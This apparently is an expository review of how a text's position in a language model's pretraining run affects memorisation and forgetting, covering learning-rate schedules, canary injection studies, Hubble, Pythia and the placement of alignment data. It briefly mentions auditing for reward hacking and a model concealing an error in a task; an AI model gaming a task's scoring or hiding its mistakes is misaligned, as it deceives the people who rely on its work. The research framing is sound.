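# How the position of data within pretraining affects what a language model retains

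## How a pretraining run is ordered, and what "retaining" data can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers start with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and train it on a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other documents. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and it comes before the fine-tuning that turns the model into an assistant. The model usually goes through the documents once, so each document has a position in the run. A document may come early, while the network still produces gibberish, or in the last hours of the run. The finished model retains some documents better than others. Developers can choose the position of at least the data they care about most. That data can include alignment data, which is text they write or select to influence the model's values and conduct.

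### One pass through the data

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss on a token in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 6.9 if it was one in a thousand. The average loss over a text measures how badly the model predicts it.

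Training goes in steps. In each step the model processes a batch of text, and the software computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss on that batch. An optimiser then changes the parameters so as to lower it. Without the refinements, the rule is:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

Most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient for each parameter and also shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step.

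The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released with their data and training logs. The seven-billion-parameter model took 1.1 million pretraining steps. Each batch held 2,432 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 19.9 million tokens, for a total of 21.92 trillion. An article of a thousand tokens therefore makes up about one twenty-thousandth of the data for a single update, out of more than a million updates. The team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point in training, about every 250 steps and usually kept one in every 5,000 steps for evaluation. Researchers who study timing depend on these copies to test the same model before and after it has processed a given text.

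Some documents appear more than once in a pretraining run, and so have more than one position in it. This happens because text is copied between web pages and some near-duplicates remain in the data, and because some developers repeat data on purpose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) repeated some of its higher-quality sources within the pretraining mix, and *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made four passes over about 570 billion tokens.

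### The learning rate and its schedule

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. If it is too high, the updates overshoot and the loss may rise sharply; if it is too low, training is slow. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* shows both problems on a one-billion-parameter model, where a rate of 0.05 made the loss diverge almost at once and 0.0001 was stable but slow. The best rate also changes during a run, so developers adjust it on a schedule.

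Nearly every schedule starts with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises from close to zero to its peak. For the 7B K2-Horizon model, this took 3,000 steps, under 0.3 per cent of pretraining. Schedules differ after the warmup.

A cosine schedule starts to fall straight after warmup, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) gives the usual form. With x as the fraction of the run completed and ρ as the final rate divided by the peak, usually 0.1:

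learning rate = peak × [(1 + ρ)/2 + (1 − ρ)/2 × cos(πx)]

Linear decay lowers the learning rate to zero in a straight line. A step schedule holds the rate at its peak and then drops it abruptly; in DeepSeek LLM's pretraining, the drops came at 80 and 90 per cent of the run. Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) also holds the peak rate for most of the run, then lowers it smoothly over the last tenth or fifth.

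The table gives the learning rate as a percentage of its peak, ignoring warmup.

| Schedule | 10% of run | 50% of run | 90% of run | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to a tenth of peak | 98 | 55 | 12 | 10 |
| Linear decay to zero | 90 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Step drops at 80% and 90% | 100 | 100 | 32, then 10 | 10 |
| WSD, linear decay to zero over the last 20% | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| *K2-Horizon* 7B, pretraining and midtraining together | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

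Nine tenths of the way through training, the learning rate may therefore be at its peak or at a tenth of its peak, depending on the schedule. This is one reason why a text's position is connected to how well the model retains it. "Late in training" is also a rather imprecise description of an experiment unless the schedule is specified.

WSD is popular largely because it is convenient. A cosine schedule requires the developer to choose the length of the run in advance, whereas a run at a constant learning rate can continue for as long as computing power is available. In Hugging Face's comparison, cosine was ahead through the middle of the run and WSD caught up during its decay. *Straight to Zero* (2025) argues for a linear decay to zero over the more common cosine decay to a tenth of the peak rate, while the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) finds conflicting results on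 whether the shape of the decay matters much. Gao and colleagues dropped the decay, arguing that it weakens the influence of the good data that comes last.

Developers often change the data and the learning rate at the same time. Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025), in *MiniLingua*, trained a one-billion-parameter model for 13 European languages. In the final tenth of pretraining, they reduced the learning rate linearly to zero and raised the share of high-quality text to 30 per cent. This is a sensible way to train a model, but it does not isolate the effect of timing. If the model retains data from the final tenth unusually well or badly, either change could be responsible.

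### From pretraining to post-training

The 7B K2-Horizon model's training stages followed an order that is now fairly typical. Pretraining used 21.92 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a late stage with the same next-token objective and a more selective data mix, used about 1.9 trillion, or 8 per cent of the tokens used to train the base model (the model at the end of midtraining). During midtraining, the developers shifted the mix towards long documents, reasoning and records of AI agents at work, lengthened the sequences in stages from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak.

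Post-training came next. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and the updates make successful behaviour more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, here over 250 billion tokens, about 1% of the total. K2-Horizon's developers did reinforcement learning before fine-tuning, whereas Olmo 3's developers did reinforcement learning last. The relative sizes of the stages also vary. Olmo 3 had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and only 100 billion of midtraining, followed by another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text it could process at once.

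Continual pretraining resumes next-token training on a model whose original run has finished, often to add a language or a specialism. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a large case that used about 974 billion tokens of mixed English and Indian-language text, then 195 billion of higher-quality text, then 100 billion of long documents. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use the similar phrase "continued pretraining" more narrowly, for a complete switch to specialised data, and reserve "midtraining" for a phase that keeps general text in the mix.

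The stages of training overlap more than their names suggest. Both K2-Horizon and Olmo 3 included data in the style of post-training during midtraining. K2-Horizon used agent records in a chat format, and Olmo 3 used instructions and worked reasoning. Developers do this partly because they expect data near the end of base training to strongly influence the result. There is therefore no natural point where training on raw text alone ends and training on alignment data begins.

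### Four things that "retained" can mean

The strictest sense of "retaining" is recitation, or extractable memorisation. A researcher gives the model the opening of a training document and checks whether it produces the next stretch, often 50 tokens, word for word. (*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) notes that some authors call this "discoverable" memorisation and keep "extractable" for text that can be drawn out with a prompt of any kind.) A correct completion does not by itself prove memorisation, because a good model can complete a predictable sentence it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages. The model completed the last ten tokens of about 7.5 per cent of the passages in its training data, and it did so for comparable unseen passages roughly a quarter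 as often. To account for this, the paper ranks each candidate against N matched passages from outside the training data. If k of those score at least as high as the candidate, the chance of a false alarm is (k + 1)/(N + 1). With 99 unseen passages, none of which scores as high as the candidate, the chance is 1 per cent.

A model may also predict a text better for having trained on it and still be unable to recite it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined this through a comparison between models that had the document in their training data and models that did not. In terms of loss:

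counterfactual memorisation of a text = loss without it in training − loss with it in training

Retraining a large model without one document is too expensive to do routinely, so researchers often compare the document with similar unseen text instead. Training on a document can affect a model in ways that ordinary use doesn't reveal. Cooper and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 70B gave a 50-token passage from a book a probability above a threshold somewhere between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, that was enough to indicate memorisation. A passage with a probability that low will never turn up in text sampled from the model.

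A model can also hold only a limited amount of this. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that capacity, a model they mention with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would have about 0.002 bits per token if it spread its capacity evenly. In practice repeated texts take up far more than their share, but the expected trace of an ordinary document that appears once is still tiny.

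Knowledge and skill need a different test, because a model can learn what a document teaches and lose its wording. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated news articles, blog posts and other documents about events that never happened. They fine-tuned existing base models on a mix that was 5 per cent fiction, then asked questions that a strong model could not answer without having seen the documents. The models learned facts, and the conditions that favoured this differed from those that favoured recitation. Varied documents improved the answers more than bare lists of the facts, which gave the smallest gain. When the share of fiction rose to 50 or 100 per cent, the models appeared to memorise the text without ever generalising from it. Some of the gain in correct answers may have come from familiarity with the fiction in general and not from learning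 particular facts.

Finally, a model can retain a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across situations. Measuring it requires putting the model in many new situations and counting what it does. Asking what an honest assistant would do tests knowledge, and a model can answer perfectly and then conceal an error in its next task. *K2-Horizon* evaluates safety in conversation separately from safety in agentic work, and includes an audit for reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. These results depend on the scenarios and prompts, so they are noisier than a loss.

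An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a developer adds ten thousand short stories to the pretraining data, all about AI systems that admit their mistakes. In one, a ferry company's booking assistant finds that it has put two coach parties on the 6.40 sailing, which nobody else has noticed. The assistant tells the harbour office, moves one party and leaves the original entry in the log. The developer trains the model on this story once, a fifth of the way through the run.

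After training, a researcher prompts the model with the story's opening lines, and the model continues with something about fog rather than the original text. Its loss on the story is no lower than on another story that the developer wrote to the same pattern but held out of training. Neither recitation nor loss shows that the model retained the document. Yet the model can explain why someone correcting a log should leave the wrong entry in place. It also reports its mistake when it misplaces a pallet while managing warehouse stock, although none of the stories involved a warehouse.

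These results are compatible because the story was one of ten thousand. Removing it would have changed nothing measurable, but removing the whole set might have changed both what the model knows and how it acts. The comparison with the sister story measures only what one document contributed, while the questions and the warehouse measure what the set contributed. So evidence that a model forgets individual early documents does not, by itself, show that early alignment data is wasted. Conversely, a model might be able to recite a code of conduct perfectly without following it.

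### Forgetting, and the question of placement

Later training can damage whole abilities as well as what a model retains of individual texts. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers commonly measure it as the rise in loss on general pretraining text after fine-tuning on something narrower. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) approximate this rise as ½ × d² × κ, where d is the distance that fine-tuning moves the parameters and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction, meaning how steeply the loss climbs as the parameters move away. In their 60-million-parameter models, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after standard pretraining, but by 0.1 after a method that steers towards flatter regions, and both performed equally well on the code. How much a model forgets also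 depends on the later training. Gao and colleagues report that conventional fine-tuning lowered their models' general benchmark scores, while training on the same type of data in much larger batches, over two trillion tokens, raised them. Neither loss nor benchmark scores can show whether a disposition has survived.

This matters when a developer has a fixed amount of alignment data and must decide whether to use it early, late or throughout. In a run like that of the 7B K2-Horizon model, 20 billion tokens of alignment data would fill about a thousand of the 1.1 million pretraining batches. The developer could use the data near the start, so that everything else the model learns comes after it, or save it for midtraining, when the learning rate is falling and post-training is close. Spread over the whole of pretraining, the data would make up about two of the 2,432 sequences in each batch.

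## How the trace of a single example fades after it is seen

When a model trains on a document, its loss on that document drops, but most of the drop disappears as the model trains on other data. Researchers have measured how quickly this happens by inserting marked text at a known training step and then tracking the model's loss on it.

### The injection experiment

The experiment starts with two copies of a model from the same checkpoint. At a chosen step, one copy trains on a batch of marked examples that the other never sees. Both then continue training on ordinary data, and at intervals the researcher tests whether the copies can still be told apart by how they respond to the marked examples. This is easy at first, and the model counts as having forgotten the examples once the test does no better than guessing.

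The test is a form of membership inference, working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. Since any model has a low loss on predictable text, better methods subtract the loss of reference models trained without the text. This comes close to measuring counterfactual memorisation.

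In language models, the marked examples are often canaries, random strings that the model cannot predict from the rest of its training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a small collection of financial news and trained a character-level model on it. When they ranked the numbers that could have filled that place by loss, the planted number had the lowest. The number with the next lowest loss differed by a single digit, and the model assigned it about one-fifteenth the probability.

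Exposure turns this rank into a score:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

Nine digits allow a billion numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. A canary ranked first therefore has an exposure of 29.9, and one ranked thousandth has an exposure of 19.9. A canary the model has never seen would typically fall halfway down the list, where exposure is 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need.

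Exposure scores from different experiments are hard to compare. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (*Unmasking the Secret Code*, 2026) found that, in fine-tuning experiments, measured memorisation could change substantially depending on when a canary appeared or on the other canaries around it, even when the number of repetitions stayed the same.

### The first measurements

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, measured forgetting in models of text, speech and images. Their 110-million-parameter language model made one pass over C4, a large web text dataset, in 83,216 steps. They injected a single batch of 4,096 random-token canaries, in which some strings appeared once and others up to 100 times. Exposure reached about 2, then returned to the baseline of 1 within 10,000 steps, about an eighth of the run.

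An exposure of 2 places a canary a quarter of the way down the list, so this model had memorized its canaries only weakly. The speech-recognition model had memorized its own much more strongly. These were recordings of randomly chosen words, which the researchers mixed into the data from the beginning, with up to 20 copies of each, and removed at step 50,000. For the canaries with 20 copies, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the next 10,000 steps, making them about 330 times harder to guess. Exposure then fell more slowly, taking another 40,000 steps to reach roughly 2, which was still slightly above the level for canaries the model had not been trained on.

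The image classifier trained for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, of about 5,000 steps each. Ten epochs after the researchers injected ten copies of some images, membership inference still had a precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were correct) of about 65 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. The classifier's accuracy on such images had settled by 20,000 steps after injection, which suggested complete forgetting, but the precision of membership inference was still around 70 per cent then.

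### What makes a trace last longer

Repetition had the clearest effect. Precision took roughly 20,000 steps to fall below 70 per cent with ten copies of an image, but was already below that after 200 steps with one copy. Images that were still hard for a fully trained classifier also remained detectable for much longer than easy ones, which the model forgot almost at once. This makes sense if an easy example barely changes the model.

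A sudden fall in the learning rate also protected some examples. The researchers cut the rate to a tenth at epoch 60. Images injected just before the cut were still easy to detect 14,000 steps later, because the update they produced was about ten times as large as each of the updates that followed. Images injected just after the cut faded unusually fast, an effect that lasted for about two epochs and that Jagielski and colleagues tentatively attribute to instability after the change. Using a higher or lower learning rate throughout made little difference, since it changed an example's own update and all the later ones together. (The optimiser's weighting of updates makes this more complicated in a modern language model.)

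An example's position in training had little effect on how fast its trace faded. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, images injected at epoch 20 faded faster than later ones, but there was little change between epochs 40 and 80. The language model showed no clear trend, and canaries injected 10 per cent of the way through the run faded much like those injected halfway. These comparisons measure fading from the moment of injection. In a finished model, an example from the first tenth of the run has had far longer to fade than one from the last tenth, so early examples can leave weaker traces even if every example fades at the same speed.

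### Why the trace fades

Jagielski and colleagues explain the fading with a much simpler learner, which estimates the average of a stream of random numbers. Its only parameter is its current guess, θ. With learning rate η, each new number x changes the guess as follows:

new θ = (1 − 2η) × old θ + 2η × x

Every step therefore shrinks the contribution of all earlier numbers by the same factor and adds a new random contribution. Suppose two copies start with the same guess, and one trains on a marked number v while the other trains on −v. Each copy then trains on its own random data. After k of these further steps, the average gap between the two guesses is 4η(1 − 2η)ᵏv.

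With a learning rate of 0.01 and a marked number three standard deviations from the mean, the gap one step after the injection is nearly six times as large as the random variation in each guess. After a hundred steps, the gap has shrunk to about an eighth of its original size, while the variation from new data has grown fivefold. The gap is then a sixth as large as the variation, and someone looking at one of the guesses could hardly tell which number it came from.

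The theorem puts a limit on how distinguishable the two copies can be. It uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, with a setting α that controls how heavily it weighs unlikely outcomes. For numbers with variance σ², and any learning rate between 0 and one half:

divergence after k steps ≤ (2α / k) × v² / σ²

The upper limit on the divergence falls as the number of later steps grows. It is higher for a more unusual v, which fits the finding that hard examples take longer to forget. At any fixed learning rate, the true divergence eventually falls much faster than the limit, roughly exponentially. The theorem is about estimating an average, which is not what a neural network does, and the paper offers it as intuition for the experiments.

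The argument depends on the observer not knowing which random data came after the marked example. An observer who knows the full training set and the order of the batches can repeat the training with and without the example, and compare both results with the real model. Because the later data is identical in both runs, its effects cancel out. The gap between the runs still shrinks but never reaches zero, so in principle the observer can always tell them apart. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on a small classifier of clothing images. The model appeared to forget steadily when the observer lacked this knowledge, but for examples seen in epoch 5, the informed observer was still right 97 per cent of the time after 95 epochs of training. The researchers attributed the remaining 3 per cent to small random differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic.

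In some learners, an early example can also have a permanent, visible effect. The paper constructs one using k-means, an algorithm that divides data into a fixed number of clusters. The data has three natural clusters but the algorithm is allowed only two, so it has to merge a pair. One unusual point near the start can decide which pair it merges, and adding hundreds of ordinary points does not undo the choice. An early example could in principle affect a neural network in the same way. The experiments found no sign of this, though the paper acknowledges that existing tests may be poor at detecting it.

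### Facts planted in a larger model

Random strings are an unusual test of a language model's memory because they have no meaning and no connection with anything else it learns. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used invented facts instead. They wrote 120 encyclopaedia-style passages with GPT-4, including one about the fortieth government of Mars, and resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open language model, from several checkpoints. They trained it on a third of the passages once, another third ten times at intervals of 100 steps, and the remaining third in ten different wordings. They then continued ordinary pretraining for about 1,500 steps.

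The researchers tracked the probability of a key phrase in three settings: an exact sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a new sentence that required combining several facts. In all three, the log-probability rose sharply when the model trained on the passage and then fell. Knowledge built up only when the next encounter came before the gain from the last one had disappeared.

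They measured the fraction of the gain that remained after the last encounter. It fell in a nearly straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of time:

change in the fraction retained ≈ −a × log₁₀(later step / earlier step)

For exact sentences that the 7-billion-parameter model had seen repeatedly, a was about 0.25 at the middle checkpoint, so the model lost a quarter of its peak gain between the 10th and 100th steps and another quarter between the 100th and 1,000th. The paper calls this a power law, but the fitted line is logarithmic. Extending the line suggests that the gain would vanish after about 100 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. This estimate is rough because that is about fifteen times longer than the period the researchers observed.

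Repeating a passage word for word produced a larger initial gain than paraphrasing it, even on questions worded differently from the passage. But the gain from exact repetition also tended to fade faster, and by step 2,000 the two methods had produced about the same result.

Chang and colleagues also varied the stage of pretraining. The model gained no more from a passage after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion. It seemed to forget repeated passages more slowly at the later checkpoint, where a was 0.20, compared with 0.26 at the earliest. But the learning rate had fallen by almost two thirds between those checkpoints, and when the researchers trained from each at the same constant rate, the later model no longer had an advantage. This agrees with the finding on ImageNet that position has little effect of its own.

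Their test of batch size compared batches of 2,048 and 128 sequences. The smaller batches gave a larger immediate gain, as expected when a passage makes up more of the update, but the model then forgot faster. For repeated exact sentences at the middle checkpoint, the estimated point of complete loss fell from about 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Much of this 37-fold difference comes from counting in tokens, because a model with small batches makes sixteen times as many updates on the same amount of text. Counted in steps, the estimate fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. The researchers also restarted the optimiser for the small-batch runs and tried no other sizes, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even so, if a rare fact recurs at intervals longer than the model takes to forget it, its effect may never accumulate, however long training continues.

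### Repetition and timing across a whole run

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built *Hubble*, a set of language models for studying memorisation. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies of invented people, test questions and other texts into the training data for some runs. They chose at random how many copies of each text to include, from none to 256, so the texts they left out provide a fair comparison.

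The table shows how well a simple loss-based test separated inserted texts from texts of the same kind that were left out of training. The score is the chance that the test ranks a random inserted text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. All four rows are for models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Text and model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
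|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books, 1B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Passages from little-read books, 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies, 1B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Biographies, 8B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy left almost no trace that this test could detect. The larger model needed fewer copies, and memorisation was weaker when the same number of copies was spread through 500 billion tokens than through 100 billion. Varied wording again had a different effect from exact repetition. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies was worse at filling in a missing detail when given the rest of the biography, but better when given only the person's name.

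Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and confined the inserted texts to one half or one quarter of the run. The final model showed no memorisation of texts that came only in the first quarter. In checkpoints from these runs, memorisation of texts with 256 copies rose as the copies appeared, peaked when they stopped, and then declined. When the texts came only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the copies were spread over the whole run.

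The late texts did better even though the learning rate was then between about a quarter and a tenth of its peak. But putting all the copies into one quarter also brought them closer together, so the model had less time to forget one copy before the next. This spacing effect confounds the comparison between the last quarter and the whole run, but not the one between the first and last quarters. Wei and colleagues did not vary the batch size. They recommend placing sensitive data early, whereas a developer would place data worth keeping late.

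*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most exact version of the experiment so far. The researchers repeated the official 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, but replaced 0.135 per cent of the tokens with real documents they had chosen. The Allen Institute for AI's released model served as the control, since the researchers could reproduce the order of its data. They matched similar documents into 7,814 pairs and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random.

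For new documents that the model saw once, training raised the probability of each token by about 2 per cent on average. With the untouched copy of the model for comparison, the detection score was 0.77, well above Hubble's scores for documents seen once. So a single exposure leaves a trace, but detecting it takes a very good reference model. Even then, the basic test caught only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies of a document, up to the maximum of 32.

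When a document appeared in training made little difference to its effect on the finished model. The checkpoints are still consistent with Hubble, because they show that early documents faded. Those from the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end. Late documents had less time to fade, but they also started with a smaller effect because the learning rate fell linearly to zero. In Hubble's runs the rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, which may be why late texts came out so far ahead there.

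Banaei and colleagues also found that inserting papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints, improved the model's predictions of unseen arXiv papers. This shared gain was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from training on the specific paper being predicted. As with the invented stories about AI systems, comparing a document with its partner misses the shared gain, so it cannot show whether that gain fades as fast as the extra one.

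### Whether forgotten text is erased

All of these results depend on the test used. In Hubble, some passages with four copies had a measurably lower loss, although the model could not recite them. Someone who knows the batch order can also detect traces that others cannot. "Forgotten" therefore means that a particular test no longer detects the example, and a more sensitive test may still do so.

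A fact can also leave a trace after a model can no longer recall it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned new facts one after another and became unable to answer questions about some of the earlier ones. For forgotten facts that it had learned from repeated statements, the model still kept about 69 per cent of the original gain in log-probability on a sentence stating the fact. When it answered wrongly, it usually gave the newest fact instead.

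Later training can also make lost text extractable again. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and other models on text containing real email addresses from Enron's archive. Each address appeared once. At ten points in training, the researchers gave the model 25,000 unrelated prompts and searched its output for addresses from the training data. Some addresses appeared at one checkpoint, vanished at the next and returned later, after the model had trained on text that shared fragments with them. Others became extractable only later in training, which the researchers call assisted memorisation.

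To test the cause of assisted memorisation, the researchers went back to the previous checkpoint, removed later text that contained the names in the affected addresses, and trained again. Only 10 of the 177 addresses then appeared, so the related text had contributed to the effect beyond the additional training itself. In a smaller test with four addresses, training on fresh batches of data made them extractable in only about 36 per cent of trials.

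The removal test shows that the later text was necessary, but the model may not have kept a trace of the earlier address. A model that has just learned a surname and knows how a company forms its addresses could have assembled some of them from parts. Fine-tuning on a small dataset also differs greatly from pretraining on trillions of tokens. Even so, a developer who checks a model once and finds nothing cannot assume that the result will hold after the next stage of training. Borkar and colleagues advise checking for data from every stage of a model's training.

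## Whether position decides what is memorised over a whole run

In the injection experiments, researchers inserted a few marked texts into the training data and tracked how the model forgot them. If the developers publish the order of the data, researchers can also check, across the millions of ordinary texts in a pretraining run, whether the model memorised more of those that came late. Two groups did this with the same family of models, Pythia, and reached opposite conclusions.

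For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, so that others could study how language models develop. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each dataset, they used the same data in the same order for every size. Each run had 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, or 300 billion tokens in total. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times.

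### A test that found no effect

The researchers expected the models to memorise texts seen late in training more than those seen early. They pictured a model as adding new information to its internal representation and then gradually integrating it, which would leave recent text closest to its original form. If so, a developer could protect sensitive text just by moving it earlier in the run.

To test this, they prompted a model with the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They then counted the memorised sequences in each batch of 512 and compared these counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes how many random events occur in a fixed interval when their average rate never changes. If the average is λ per batch, then:

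probability of finding k memorised sequences = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted this very well, both with and without deduplication. The researchers concluded that order has little effect on memorisation, and that developers can't prevent it by placing a text at the beginning or the end. They still recommended putting sensitive text at the beginning, so that engineers could check whether a partly trained model had memorised it before paying for the whole run. A companion paper, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), found that sequences memorised by a partly trained model were usually still memorised at the end, but that the early check missed many of the sequences that the final model memorised.

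The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison pools the counts from all the batches and ignores their order. A trend would show up only as a wider spread in the counts. Suppose the average batch contains 8 memorised sequences, and the rate climbs steadily from 7 at the start of the run to 9 at the end. The standard deviation of the counts would be 2.89 instead of 2.83, which is hard to see on a plot, yet the second half of the run would contain 13 per cent more memorised sequences than the first. With about 286,000 batches, a direct comparison of the two halves would clearly reveal that difference.

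### Estimating what training on a text added

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, returned to the same models with a different measure. They wanted the counterfactual memorisation of a group of texts that the model trained on at step g, as it stood at some later checkpoint c:

τ(g, c) = average log-probability of the texts at c − what it would have been at c without training on them

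The usual substitute for the second term is the model's score on held-out text, which it never trained on. But held-out text may be slightly easier or harder than the training text, for instance because the developers removed duplicates from only one of them. This difference could easily be larger than the effect of memorisation.

Lesci and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that economists use to estimate the effect of a policy. An economist might compare the change in employment in a region that raised its minimum wage with the change over the same period in a region that did not. Here, the "policy" is training on a batch. If Y is the average log-probability of a sequence, the estimate is:

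τ(g, c) ≈ [Y(trained, c) − Y(trained, g − 1)] − [Y(held out, c) − Y(held out, g − 1)]

The calculation needs only four numbers. The ones in this table are invented.

| Average log-probability of a sequence | Just before training on the batch | At a later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch the model trained on | −4,300 | −4,150 | +150 |
| Held-out text | −4,280 | −4,140 | +140 |

The model improved by 140 on text it had never trained on, because it got better at predicting English in general. The other 10 is the estimated effect of training on the batch, or about 0.005 per token in a sequence of 2,048. The batch was slightly harder to predict from the beginning, so comparing only the two later scores would give −10 and wrongly suggest that training on the batch had made the model worse at predicting it.

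The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that, without training on the batch, the model would have improved equally on the batch and the held-out text. The second is that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. Copies of the batch's text elsewhere in the run could break the first assumption by improving the model on the batch but not on the held-out text. To reduce this risk, the researchers studied the models trained on deduplicated data.

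Difference-in-differences can also be much more precise. Some sequences are far harder to predict than others, so the average score of a small sample depends heavily on which sequences happen to be in it. But a sequence that is hard at one checkpoint is usually hard at the next, and subtracting its earlier score removes most of this variation. If scores have variance σ² across n sequences, and the correlation between a sequence's earlier and later scores is ρ, then:

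variance of the average score = σ² / n

variance of the average change = 2σ² × (1 − ρ) / n

With a correlation of 0.99, for example, the second variance is a fiftieth of the first.

This let the researchers work with a small sample. They chose ten batches at random from every 1,000 steps of training and took ten sequences from each batch, for a total of 14,300 training sequences. They added 2,000 held-out sequences and measured the log-probability of every sequence at 96 checkpoints, from the untrained model to step 95,000, where the first pass through the data ends. They call the resulting grid of estimates for each model its memorisation profile. It has one row for each block of training steps and one column for each checkpoint.

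### Strong early effects and a late advantage

The immediate effect of training on a text was strongest early in the run and declined along with the cosine learning rate. "Immediate" is approximate, because checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart and for most texts the effect had hundreds of steps to fade before it was measured. The effect of each text then shrank as training continued, and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. At step 95,000, the model had memorised the most recent blocks best, and many earlier ones showed no statistically significant trace.

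An early text therefore had a larger effect than a late one at first, but a smaller effect by the end of training. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both. When the rate is high, each text changes the model a lot, but so do the texts that follow, and their changes overwrite the earlier ones. Near the end, when the rate is low, each text makes a smaller change and less of it is lost. They offer this as a hypothesis, since all the models they studied used a cosine schedule.

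The blocks without a significant trace may still have left a small one, because each estimate rests on 100 training sequences and the researchers widened the margins of error to allow for the thousands of estimates in each grid. Averaging over all the texts of the same age made the test more sensitive, and the levelling-off appeared in these averages. This result is a check on the estimate by Chang and colleagues that invented facts in OLMo would fade completely after about 25,000 steps. In Pythia the fading slowed at around that age, and some trace remained in the larger models.

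The 70-million-parameter model kept no lasting trace that the method could detect, while larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. The overall pattern was similar across sizes, and the profile of the 410-million-parameter model predicted that of the largest model well. The two smallest models predicted it less well, perhaps because their training was unstable. If this holds elsewhere, a developer could test an ordering of the data on a fairly small model first.

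These results describe a model two-thirds of the way through training, at step 95,000 of 143,000. On a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak, the learning rate at that step is still about a third of the peak, so the late advantage appeared well before the rate reached its minimum. Over the next 48,000 steps the models were trained on many of the same documents again, cut into different sequences, so a text from the first pass no longer had just one position. The researchers report that period separately. The texts that looked best memorised at step 95,000 had also had the least time to be forgotten. Some of their advantage would probably have disappeared by the end of the run, although the falling learning rate would have slowed this.

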